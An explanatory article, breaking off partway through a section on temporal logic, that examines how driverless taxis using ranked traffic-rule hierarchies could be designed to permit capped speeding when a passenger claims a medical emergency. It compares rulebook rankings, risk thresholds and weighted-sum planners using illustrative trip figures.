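# Passenger emergencies and permitted rule-breaking in driverless cars with ranked traffic rules

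## The problem of a passenger who says it is an emergency

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in US cities. The software that drives these cars has to take account of speed limits, signals, lane markings and other traffic laws. These rules sometimes conflict, so some developers rank them. The car may then break a lower rule when it has no other way to keep a higher one. This raises the question of whether a passenger who reports a medical emergency should be able to make the car break rules it would otherwise keep.

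In a hypothetical case, a passenger in a driverless taxi reports chest pain and asks to go to a hospital. The trip takes 14 minutes if the car obeys the law, 11 minutes at 20 km/h over the speed limit, and 9.5 minutes at 50 km/h over the limit and through two red lights. These numbers are illustrative. Saving the first 3 minutes requires 20 km/h of excess speed, and saving another minute and a half requires a further 30 km/h and running both red lights.

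An early essay from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School raised the question of whether robot cars should ever break the law, such as by speeding in an emergency. The essay's concern was judgment, because people presume that a newly licensed human will act sensibly in situations the driving test leaves out, but an automated car has no track record to support the same presumption.

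### From a destination to a moving car

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a typical driverless car turns a goal into motion. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning feed a perception system, which places the car on a map and tracks the objects around it. A mission planner then computes a route. A behavioural planner makes local decisions, such as whether to stay in lane or proceed through a junction. A trajectory planner turns each decision into a path with timing, and a controller sends the matching commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. In the chest-pain case, the mission planner handles the new destination, while the two planners below it handle speeding and passing red lights.

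*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys the several points at which traffic rules enter this process. Some systems write a rule as a hard constraint, so that the trajectory planner excludes any speed above the limit. Others attach a penalty to breaking the rule, which the planner weighs against other aims. Some remove whole manoeuvres from the behavioural planner's options, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. Many also run a separate monitor that checks the finished plan against the rules and rejects it if it breaks them. A permission to speed would therefore have to apply at all of these points. If the planner relaxed the limit but the monitor did not, the monitor would reject the faster plan.

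Rules conflict even on ordinary trips. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when they pass a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. When a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a driverless car cannot pass it without breaking one of these rules, unless the lane is wide enough for two cars and the gap.

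A rule hierarchy ranks driving rules by priority to determine which one takes precedence in such a conflict. Researchers call the formal version a rulebook. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a simple example in which avoiding a collision outranks using turn signals correctly.

To measure how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, the planner needs a violation metric as well as the ranking. The metric is a number that is zero when the trajectory fully complies and grows as the violation gets worse. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays into the next lane by a maximum of one metre can score 1 m against the rule of staying in lane.

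The choice of metric matters a good deal. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a paper from the driverless-car company nuTonomy, work through three metrics for a speed limit of 45 km/h. The crudest gives 0 to a car that always stays below the limit and 1 to any other car. They consider it of little practical use, because it treats slight and gross speeding alike. Their second metric counts the time the car spends above the limit, and their third multiplies that time by the highest excess speed. Applied to the chest-pain case, on the assumption that the car exceeds the limit for the whole of both fast trips, the metrics give these scores:

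| Trip | On/off score | Minutes above limit | Minutes × highest excess (km/h) | Red lights passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, 14 min | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 km/h over, 11 min | 1 | 11 | 220 | 0 |
| 50 km/h over, 9.5 min | 1 | 9.5 | 475 | 2 |

Both fast trips get the same on/off score. Counting minutes puts them in the wrong order, because the most dangerous trip ends sooner and so appears to break the speed limit less. Only the product ranks them as most people would. A designer who planned to allow speeding in emergencies would therefore have to choose the metric before settling the ranking.

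An emergency claim is a passenger's statement, by voice, button or app, that someone in the car needs urgent medical care. The statement may be true, mistaken or deliberately false. Unlocking a violation means allowing it because of an emergency claim when the car would otherwise forbid it. A cap is a limit on an unlocked violation that stays in force during the emergency. If speeding is capped at 20 km/h over the limit and passing red lights remains forbidden, the car may make the 11-minute trip but not the 9.5-minute trip. Even the 11-minute trip goes well beyond the leeway that designers have so far built in for everyday driving. Manas and colleagues cite one project that allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match real enforcement, or 2.5 km/h on a 50 km/h road.

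### Three ways to permit a violation

One way to permit a violation is to rank another rule higher. Censi and colleagues describe a car that is moving too fast to stop for an obstacle. If it stays in its lane it will collide, and if it swerves it will cross a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the planner chooses the swerve. The swerve still counts as a violation, but a lesser one than the collision.

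It is less obvious which higher rule would justify speeding to a hospital. Censi and colleagues do propose a rule for minimising harm, but it measures the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. If nobody crashes, all three trips in the chest-pain case score zero on it, however ill the passenger is. The designers would have to add a new rule, such as keeping the time to medical care as short as possible, and then find a place for it. Above both the speed limit and the red-light rule, the new rule selects the 9.5-minute trip. Above the speed limit but below the red-light rule, it selects the 11-minute trip. (This assumes that no other rule separates the three.)

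The second way is to write an exception into the rule itself. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, reproduced in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, forbids drivers to cross a solid line on their side of the road. But it lets them cross where necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. A driver who crosses under these conditions does not break the rule. Manas and colleagues report a formal counterpart, in which a base rule forbids crossing a solid line and a separate layer lists the conditions that override it, such as a stalled vehicle ahead.

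A medical exception could take the same form: do not exceed the limit unless a passenger has claimed an emergency, and then do not exceed it by more than 20 km/h. The cap would be written into the rule, where anyone can read it. A car's sensors can check whether a vehicle ahead is stationary and whether the road is clear, and the car can register that a passenger has pressed a button. It is much harder to establish whether the passenger is having a heart attack. The drafters therefore have to choose between a condition the car can test, such as a button press, and the one they care about, which is a real emergency.

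The remaining way is to forbid the act and excuse it afterwards. Human drivers have the necessity defence, which a court may accept from someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) presents a software version. A monitor records a potential violation when a vehicle crosses a red light, and a further step classes it as mitigated if the vehicle is an ambulance or punishable if it is an ordinary car. Because the classification depends on the type of vehicle, the same violation by a taxi with a heart patient on board would be punishable unless somebody added a rule for it.

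Excusing a violation afterwards works poorly for driverless cars. A human driver decides to speed during the emergency, but a driverless car follows a program its developers wrote perhaps months earlier. If the program forbids speeding absolutely, the car never speeds and a court has nothing to excuse. If the program allows speeding when a passenger claims an emergency, the company has permitted the violation in advance, and a regulator can object before any patient is involved.

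*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives an example of such an objection. It describes a recall under the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, of a driving system whose developers had programmed it to roll through stops at up to 5.6 mph. The recall treated this built-in violation as a safety defect. The system rolled through stops routinely, not in an emergency, so the recall does not show how the regulator would view a narrow medical unlock. Scrutiny before deployment is also likely to grow. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved common safety requirements for automated driving and a shared method for validating vehicles. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July 2026, the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

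### How a medical claim differs from an obstacle in the road

The standard example of justified rule-breaking by an automated car is swerving round an obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) is an interview with the mechanical engineer Chris Gerdes, who studied the question with colleagues at Ford. Gerdes holds that an automated car should break traffic law only when this is necessary to avoid a collision, and without endangering uninvolved people. The car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way, but it may not swerve into another car. Gerdes does not discuss medical emergencies, but his principle, applied literally, rules out both of the fast trips to hospital, since neither avoids a collision.

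The medical case differs from the swerve in ways that support this strictness. The most basic is that the car's outward sensors cannot detect the reason for breaking the rule. In the swerve, the cameras and lidar can detect both the obstacle and whether the opposite lane is empty, but they cannot detect a passenger's chest pain. Sensors inside the car help a little. Fortune (2025) notes that Waymo's cars have interior cameras and microphones, and that its support team picked up "unusual activity" in a car where a passenger was giving birth. Waymo would not explain how, and a birth is far easier to observe than a heart attack. According to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, dispatchers in Austin, Texas, have a procedure for calls in which the remote assistant cannot tell whether an unresponsive passenger is breathing.

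The passenger therefore provides most of the reason for speeding and also benefits from it. A patient with real chest pain saves 3 minutes on the 11-minute trip, and a passenger who is late for a flight could save just as much by saying the same words. Waymo tells riders that its cars follow the rules and that the extra care may make trips longer. Every rider faces this small delay, and an unlock would let them avoid it.

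Much of the risk falls on other people. A car that crosses a solid line into an empty lane endangers hardly anyone, but one that runs a red light at high speed endangers the people crossing on green, who have not agreed to the risk and do not know there is a patient in the car. Gerdes's objection to involving outsiders applies more strongly to running a red light at high speed than to a careful swerve, and more strongly to the 9.5-minute trip than to the 11-minute one.

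The medical case is easier in one respect. A car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to swerve, so its developers must settle everything beforehand. A trip to hospital lasts minutes, which leaves time to question the passenger, bring in a human, and withdraw permission to break a rule if the claim no longer seems credible.

### What the car can do without breaking a rule

Speeding is only one possible response to an emergency claim. The car, or the company that runs it, also has four lawful ones:

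- reroute to a suitable hospital and drive there within the rules;
- call an ambulance to the car;
- stop at a place where an ambulance can meet it;
- connect the passenger to a remote assistant, an employee of the operator who can talk to passengers and advise or reroute the car from a distance.

Existing services already give passengers ways to get help or change the trip. Waymo says in a statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* that riders can change their destination during a trip, ask the car to pull over, or speak to support through a button on the in-car screen. They can also reach 911, the US emergency number, through the app, which alerts the support team at the same time. According to TTNews, Zoox passengers have an emergency call button above their seats, on the screen and in the app that connects them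 to a representative, who contacts first responders if necessary. None of these controls lets a passenger change how fast the car drives or which signals it obeys.

The responses can also be combined. When a passenger gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, the support team called the passenger and then 911 while the car kept heading for the hospital, according to 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025). Fortune reports that the car arrived at the hospital before the emergency services reached it.

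These alternatives change the value of an unlock, which should be measured against the best lawful response. That may not be the 14-minute lawful trip. If an ambulance could meet the car after 7 minutes (again an illustrative number), its crew would begin treatment before even the 9.5-minute trip had ended, and an ambulance may already be allowed to pass red lights. If the nearest ambulance were 20 minutes away, driving on would be better than waiting, and the unlock would save 3 minutes with the cap or 4.5 without it. The car's planner cannot determine which case applies without the ambulance's arrival time. A remote assistant in contact with the dispatcher could supply it while the car is still driving within the limit.

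## What a ranking of rules permits

The chest-pain patient gains 3 minutes, 4.5 minutes or nothing, depending on where the car's rule hierarchy places delay in reaching hospital. Censi and colleagues define their rulebook precisely enough that these gains can be worked out on paper. They do not discuss medical emergencies, and they did not propose the chest-pain rankings below, which apply their definitions to illustrative scores.

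### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including the movement of every road user, and returns a violation metric. Scoring a collision, for example, requires knowing where the pedestrians went. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the planner always has a least bad option, even when every trajectory breaks some rule. If the rules were hard constraints, it would have no trajectory to return in that case. Censi and colleagues therefore advise designers to take particular care over what a metric measures once the car has to break the rule.

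The ranking of the rules is a preorder, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A preorder allows three relations between two rules: one may rank strictly above the other, they may rank equally, or they may be unranked against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an unranked pair.

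The ranking of rules then orders the outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. In symbols, for each rule r with r(x) > r(y) there must be a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Suppose a rulebook has only two rules, with the speed limit ranked above hospital delay. The lawful 14-minute trip does worse than the 11-minute trip on delay but better on the higher-ranked speed limit, so it is at least as good. The 11-minute trip does worse on the speed limit, and there is no higher rule on which it could do better, so it is not at least as good as the lawful trip. The lawful trip is therefore strictly better, regardless of the size of the two differences.

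If a rulebook leaves two rules unranked against each other, it will leave some outcomes unranked too. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle and can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest. Between them are two rules, keeping in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle, that are not ranked against each other. Every way of passing the obstacle therefore ranks above stopping, and the shorter crossing ranks above the longer one, but squeezing past and crossing the boundary cannot be ranked against each other. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful because it leaves the manufacturer free to choose between the unranked options. That freedom would be less welcome when a passenger claims an emergency. If a regulator published a rulebook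 that left delay and the speed limit unranked, it would allow one company's cars to speed to hospital and another's to keep to the limit.

When every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, these gaps disappear and the induced order becomes the lexicographic order. The planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* uses a slightly looser arrangement in which rules may share a rank but no pair may go unranked. In its example, collisions rank first, lane keeping and the speed limit share second place, and comfort comes last. Two trajectories avoid a collision but break a second-place rule. Each is judged by the worse of its second-place scores, 0.35 for one and 0.40 for the other, and the lower score is preferred. This works only because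 the paper puts every violation on a common scale from 0 to 1.

In a lexicographic order, a lower rule affects the choice only when options tie exactly on every higher rule. Such ties are common with pass/fail rules but rare with finely graded metrics, where most of the lower rules may never affect the choice.

### The three trips under different rankings

The chest-pain case needs five rules. The collision rule uses the energy metric from Censi and colleagues, and the speed-limit rule uses their product of minutes and highest excess speed. The red-light rule counts the red lights the car runs. The delay rule counts the minutes until the car reaches the hospital. Every trip breaks the delay rule to some degree, so only the differences between trips matter. Censi and colleagues treat path length the same way. The last rule, the cap, measures how far the car's highest speed exceeds the limit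 plus 20 km/h.

| Trip | Collision | Beyond the cap (km/h) | Red lights | Speeding score | Delay (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 20 km/h over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 220 | 11 |
| 50 km/h over | 0 | 30 | 2 | 475 | 9.5 |

Suppose first that delay ranks below all the road rules. All three trips tie on collisions. The red-light rule eliminates the 9.5-minute trip, the speed-limit rule eliminates the 11-minute trip, and the planner chooses the lawful trip without applying the delay rule. This is close to the normal arrangement. Censi and colleagues' illustrative ranking for a robotaxi puts human safety at the top, and comfort and progress towards the destination at the bottom.

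If delay instead ranks directly below collisions, the 9.5-minute trip wins. But in a lexicographic order, any saving on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one, so a trip at 80 km/h over the limit that arrived one second sooner would beat the 9.5-minute trip. Only the collision rule and the car's physical limits would restrict its speed.

Placing delay between the red-light rule and the speed limit selects the 11-minute trip, but only because the fastest trip happens to run two red lights. Suppose a fourth trip goes 50 km/h over the limit, stops at both lights and takes 10.5 minutes. It ties with the 11-minute trip on red lights and has a shorter delay, so the planner would choose to drive 50 km/h over the limit.

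To rule this out, the designer has to add the cap as a separate rule. The ranking is then collisions, cap, red lights, delay, and speed limit. Both trips at 50 km/h over the limit are eliminated because they break the cap. The two remaining trips tie on red lights, and the 11-minute trip wins on delay, so the ordinary speed limit doesn't affect the choice. The cap in effect splits the speed limit into two rules, with the first 20 km/h of excess ranked below delay and any further excess ranked above it.

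Censi and colleagues similarly split the collision rule in two. They rank the rule against crashes for which the car would be at fault above the rule against crashes that someone else causes. A car that cannot stop in time then hits the obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle.

A speed cap ranked below the collision rule is not absolute, because the car could briefly exceed it to avoid a lorry that was about to hit it. Most people would probably accept that exception. A company that wanted no exceptions would have to enforce the cap outside the rulebook, for instance in the software that controls the throttle.

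Delay can also override rules other than the speed limit. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and they estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. If delay moves from the bottom of such a list to a place above the speed limit, it passes every rule in between, and the car may then break any of them to save a second. Those rules could include the distance it leaves when passing cyclists. The designer would have to decide which of the rules that delay passes need a cap of their own.

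The ranking also cannot apply to every ride, or every car would drive 20 km/h over the limit all day. The planner could switch to a different rulebook when a passenger claims an emergency. Alternatively, the delay rule could return zero unless a passenger has made such a claim. This simple exception would let the company keep a single ranking.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing automated driving against ranked rules, has the closest published example of such a change. It sorts its rules into groups because re-ranking them pair by pair would be inefficient. For an emergency vehicle on duty, the rule for making progress may move above the road-compliance group, so that an ambulance may briefly drive against traffic. The example does not mention moving the separate group of rules that bear directly on road users' safety. The vehicle's official status triggers the change, regardless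 of what a passenger says.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should set the priorities concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. They would leave the remaining priorities to manufacturers. A rule that lets a car speed past other people for a passenger's benefit concerns safety, so by their standard regulators would decide its place in the ranking.

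### Adding the rule to a system already tested

A company that already has a tested rulebook would want to know how much of its testing survives the change. Censi and colleagues prove a theorem that partly answers this. It covers three ways of changing a rulebook:

- Priority refinement gives a ranking to two rules that had none.
- Rule aggregation merges two rules of equal rank into one score that rises whenever either of them rises, such as a weighted sum with positive weights.
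- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

After any of these changes, an outcome that was strictly better than another is still strictly better. Augmentation adds a rule that ranks below all the old ones. If x was strictly better than y, x does better on at least one old rule, so the result stands even if y does better on the new one. The new rule can only break ties. If delay is added at the bottom of the chest-pain rulebook, the lawful trip still beats both of the fast ones. But if two lawful routes, of 14 and 16 minutes, tied before, the shorter one now ranks higher.

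The theorem does not extend to rules that a designer inserts higher up. Censi and colleagues show why in an appendix. Take two outcomes that differ on only one of the existing rules, which favours x. Insert a new rule above that one which favours y, and the preference reverses. They call adding rules in this way very destructive. The chest-pain case shows how much depends on the position:

| Place of the delay rule | Trips from best to worst |
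|---|---|
| No delay rule | lawful, 20 over, 50 over |
| Below the speed limit | lawful, 20 over, 50 over |
| Between red lights and the speed limit | 20 over, lawful, 50 over |
| Between collisions and red lights | 50 over, 20 over, lawful |

In the last row, the original order is completely reversed, although the designer has not removed or changed any of the old rules.

Even a cap on speeding can reverse the order of two options when it is ranked above the speed-limit rule. Driving 60 km/h over the limit for 30 seconds scores 0.5 × 60 = 30 on the speed-limit rule, while driving 5 km/h over for 10 minutes scores 10 × 5 = 50, so the old rulebook ranks the short burst as better. With the cap in place, the burst breaks a higher rule by 40 km/h, and the steady drive ranks as better. Most people would call this an improvement, but the old tests did not cover the new behaviour.

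Test results depend directly on the ranking. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* describes a pass/fail test for trajectories that a car has already driven or planned. The test searches for another trajectory that breaks the ranked rules less. If it finds one, the original fails, even if the improvement is slight. The paper says this may fail too many trajectories and suggests adding a "provisional pass". In the chest-pain case, with delay at the bottom of the ranking, the lawful trip passes and the 11-minute trip fails. If delay is ranked above the speed limit and the cap above delay, the 11-minute trip passes and the lawful trip fails. Passes under the old ranking are therefore no evidence of good behaviour under the new one.

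The definitions limit the damage a new rule can do, although Censi and colleagues do not spell this out. In a strict ranking, adding a rule can reverse the order of two trajectories only if they tie on every higher rule. Adding a delay rule just above the speed limit therefore does not change any preference decided by the higher rules on collisions and red lights. This is a reason to rank the new rule as low as possible while still letting it work.

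A conditional delay rule limits the damage further. When nobody has made an emergency claim, every trajectory scores zero on the rule, so trajectories on ordinary trips are ranked as they were before. The company's earlier tests still apply to those trips if the engineers have implemented the condition correctly and nothing triggers it by mistake. The emergency mode would start with no test record.

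### When a crash is only a possibility

The calculations so far assume that nobody crashes. A planner cannot assume that, because it has to choose a trajectory while other road users' actions are still uncertain. Its top rule therefore has to measure the risk of harm, and strict rankings work poorly with risk.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a problem for moral theories that give some reasons infinitely greater weight than others. When one of the weightier reasons probably applies but is not certain to, these theories may become irrelevant to decisions or impose absurd requirements. They may also permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. Huemer writes about ethics, not cars, but a lexicographic planner has the same structure and the same problems.

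Suppose, using invented figures for easy arithmetic, that the 14-minute trip causes 1 crash death per million trips, the 11-minute trip 3, and the 9.5-minute trip 20. If the top rule counts only collisions that are certain to happen, all three trips score zero and the rule doesn't affect the choice. If it counts expected deaths, with no tolerance, the planner chooses the lawful 14-minute trip. It would do so even if speeding raised the risk only from 1 to 1.000001 deaths per million, however much a faster trip would help the patient, because it considers the delay rule only after an exact tie.

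Such a rule would slow the car even below the speed limit. Driving at 30 km/h on a 50 km/h road is presumably safer than driving at 50, and leaving the car parked is safer still. A planner that put expected crash harm first, allowed no tolerance and followed its ranking exactly would never take anybody to hospital.

The result changes if the top rule counts the passenger's medical harm as well as crash harm. Suppose, using another invented figure, that each minute of delay after the earliest possible arrival at 9.5 minutes causes 2 deaths per million claims.

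| Trip | Crash deaths per million | Deaths from delay per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, 14 min | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 km/h over, 11 min | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 50 km/h over, 9.5 min | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The planner now chooses the 11-minute trip on the top rule alone, regardless of any cap or where the delay rule is placed. It would choose the lawful trip if each minute of delay added less than about 0.67 deaths per million, and the 9.5-minute trip if each minute added more than about 11.3. In the wide range between those values, it chooses the 11-minute trip and drives 20 km/h over the limit.

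The calculation also depends on how credible the claim is. Suppose that each minute of delay adds 4 deaths per million in real emergencies and none in false ones. If only a tenth of claims are real, a minute adds 0.4 on average, and the car should keep to the limit. Speeding becomes the safer choice once more than one claim in six is real. The car could therefore speed even if most claims were false, because the extra risk of the 11-minute trip is small compared with what a real patient gains. With a higher crash risk, the required share of real claims would rise in proportion.

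Merging the two kinds of harm, however, treats a death on the road as equal to a death in the back seat, although only the passenger asked for the faster trip. Gerdes's principle that an automated car should not endanger uninvolved people suggests a separate rule for the risk to outsiders, ranked above the passenger's medical harm. But if that rule has no tolerance, the original problem returns, because every extra km/h adds some risk for people outside the car. The ranking therefore needs a way to treat a small risk as acceptable.

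### Thresholds

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks* provides such a way. Each rule receives a risk measure ρ, which turns the uncertain violation into one number, and a threshold γ. The score of a trajectory τ becomes

max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0)

so that a trajectory scores zero as long as its risk stays at or below the threshold. All such trajectories tie, and the next rule decides between them. The paper gives this as the purpose of the threshold: it keeps the planner from improving a top rule endlessly at the expense of everything below.

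The designer can choose a different risk measure for each rule. Expected value is the average violation over all possible outcomes, and the worst case is the largest violation among them. Value at risk is the level the violation stays at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

This can be applied to the invented crash figures, with delay ranked below the crash rule but above the speed limit and the red-light rule. With a threshold of 5 deaths per million, the lawful trip and the 11-minute trip both score zero and the 9.5-minute trip scores 15, so the planner takes the 11-minute trip, which has less delay than the lawful one. With a threshold of 2, only the lawful trip scores zero, so the planner takes it. With a threshold of 25, all three trips score zero, and the planner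 takes the 9.5-minute trip through both red lights.

A risk threshold can therefore limit speeding as a fixed cap does, while also adapting to circumstances. It could forbid driving 20 km/h over the limit outside a school at closing time and allow more than that on an empty motorway. However, the threshold depends on the planner's estimate of how likely a crash is, whereas anyone can check a speed cap against the car's log. If the estimate is too low, the car will speed where it should not, and the score will still be zero. A designer could use both, so that the cap still limits speed when the risk estimate is wrong.

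An example in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* shows how much the choice of threshold matters under a fixed ranking. A car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can hold its speed in its lane, slow gently, brake hard to a stop, or hold its speed and move one metre out of its lane. The example assumes some pedestrians will take slowing as an invitation to cross, so the probability of a collision is 0.01 if the car slows gently and 0.001 if it holds its speed in its lane. The other two options avoid a collision altogether. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort below that.

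If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.001, the best option is to hold speed. With a stricter limit, the car should move over if the lane-keeping rule tolerates a deviation of one metre, and brake hard otherwise. Other settings favour slowing gently. The paper concludes that no trajectory is best for every choice of risk measure and acceptable risk. A regulator approving a medical unlock would therefore need to approve the risk measures and thresholds as well as the order of the rules, because the order alone does not determine how the car drives.

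A threshold also permits a car to break a rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) simulates a car merging onto a motorway under rules on collisions, braking by the vehicle behind, a three-second gap and comfort. The gap rule has a threshold of 2 seconds, applied to the average shortfall in the worst tenth of cases, so the car can meet the rule even if its gap in those cases averages only about one second. The starting plan already met the collision threshold, so the planner did not try to reduce the collision risk further and went on to the next rule. Its final plan exceeded only the comfort threshold, which is how the method should work.

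The last of Huemer's problems, that two actions may each be permissible while the pair is not, also arises when a threshold limits the risk of each plan. A planner looks only a few seconds ahead before planning again. If it makes a new plan every 5 seconds, an 11-minute trip takes 132 plans. Suppose the threshold allows a crash risk of one in a million per plan, and every plan reaches it. The whole trip then carries a risk of about 132 in a million, although each plan was acceptable. Neither of the papers on risk-aware rulebooks works through this case. A designer could deal with it by limiting the total risk of the trip and subtracting each plan's risk from that limit.

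### Weighted sums

The older remedy is to drop the strict ranking and give each violation a numerical penalty. The planner adds up the penalties and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. In rulebook terms, this amounts to giving the rules equal rank and aggregating them.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute of delay, 0.01 to each point of the speeding score and 0.5 to each red light. The lawful trip totals 14, the 11-minute trip 11 + 2.2 = 13.2, and the 9.5-minute trip 9.5 + 4.75 + 1 = 15.25. The planner therefore chooses the 11-minute trip, even without a cap. It also no longer speeds for trivial gains, since driving 20 km/h over the limit for 11 minutes has to save more than 2.2 minutes to lower the total.

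But the car will now break any rule if doing so saves enough time. If the trip at 50 km/h over the limit took 7 minutes instead of 9.5, its total would be 7 + 3.5 + 1 = 11.5, and the planner would choose it even though it involves running red lights. No finite penalty for running a red light would prevent this for every possible time saving.

Engineers often try to get the effect of a ranking by setting the weights far apart, for example at 100 to 10 to 1, because a weighted sum is faster to compute. It takes one optimisation problem each time the car plans. A planner with three ranks has to solve four in sequence, one for each rank and one for general performance. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) investigate when a weighted sum gives the same answer as the ranking. They work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck,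 and tested a research prototype in simulation with 25 driving rules in three ranks: safety, law and comfort.

Their theory covers convex problems, in which, among other things, any blend of two possible trajectories is also possible. For these they prove that a weighted sum reproduces the ranked choice only if the weights lie within a particular region, which depends on the car's situation. Setting the weights far apart does not ensure that they lie within it. Hajieghrary and colleagues could calculate suitable weights for eleven kinds of driving situation, and in nine of them the weights were nearly equal, at about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. In two situations the comfort rules needed a weight of at least about 89, but the usual heuristic gave them 10. Its weights were in the right order, but the lowest was too small relative to the planner's performance goal, which included keeping up the desired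 speed. A delay rule would compete with the road rules in much the same way.

Many planners square the violation, so small violations receive very small penalties. Driving 1 km/h over the limit adds a penalty of 1, while driving 10 km/h over adds 100. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that when breaking a rule would improve the rest of the plan, increasing the weight on a squared penalty makes the violation smaller, but no finite weight removes it completely. A car with a squared penalty on speeding and a reason to hurry would always go slightly over the limit.

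A weight that works at one moment may also fail at the next. If the weight on the speeding score is raised to 0.02, the 11-minute trip has a total penalty of 11 + 4.4 = 15.4 and the lawful trip has a penalty of 14, so the car keeps to the limit, as it would under a ranking with delay at the bottom. But on a longer journey that takes 20 minutes within the law or 14 minutes at 20 km/h over the limit, the lawful trip has a penalty of 20 and the fast one 14 + 5.6 = 19.6, so with the same weights the car speeds.

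Hajieghrary and colleagues found this to be the normal case. They sampled recorded drives every 2.5 seconds in fourteen kinds of situation, and no single set of weights reproduced the ranked choice at all the sampled moments in any of them. In one drive that they sampled every tenth of a second, the typical set of weights was no longer valid at the next sample. They suggest using the weighted sum with a monitor that switches to the full ranked calculation when the weights seem to be no longer valid, but their monitor detected only 55% of the cases in which the weights had stopped being valid. For an unlock, this is a reason not to rely on a large weight to enforce a limit that must hold throughout the trip.

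A ranking and a weighted sum can be combined. Collisions, the cap and the red-light rule stay at the top, in that order. Delay and ordinary speeding share a rank below them, and the designer adds the two together, with speeding at its original weight of 0.01. The trip at 50 km/h over the limit then loses because it breaks the cap, even if it takes only 7 minutes. The 11-minute trip at 20 km/h over the limit beats the lawful one because its total is lower, 13.2 against 14. If driving at that speed saved only one minute, the total would be 13 + 2.6 = 15.6 and the car would obey the limit. No time saving justifies breaking the cap, and below the cap the car speeds only when the saving is large enough.

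The designer must still justify the weight of 0.01, which implies that a minute saved for the patient is worth five minutes of driving at 20 km/h over the limit. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the extra speed raises the risk of a crash, how much a minute matters to the patient, and how often the claim of an emergency is true.

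## Exceptions written into traffic rules in temporal logic

A designer can also permit speeding by writing the emergency into the speed limit as an exception, instead of adding hospital delay to the ranking. Researchers who turn traffic codes into rules that software can check often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true over time. None of the encodings described below has an exception for a sick passenger, so the emergency formulas that follow them apply the same methods to an invented rule.

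### Operators and scores

A temporal-logic formula describes a trace, which is a record of the car's states over time. An emergency exception may need five operators:

- "Always φ" means that φ holds at every moment from now to the end of the trace.
- "Eventually φ" means that φ holds now or at some later moment.
- "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it.
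- "Once φ within the last T" means that φ held at some moment in the past T seconds or minutes.
- "φ since ψ" means that ψ held at some earlier moment and φ has held ever since.

If v is the car's speed in km/h, a 50 km/h limit becomes: always (v ≤ 50).

The simplest version, linear temporal logic (LTL), can express the order of events but not how long something lasts. *TR2MTL* (2024), a framework that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into formulas, rejects LTL for this reason. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators, and signal temporal logic (STL) does the same for continuous measurements such as speed. An exception that expires after ten minutes therefore needs MTL or STL.

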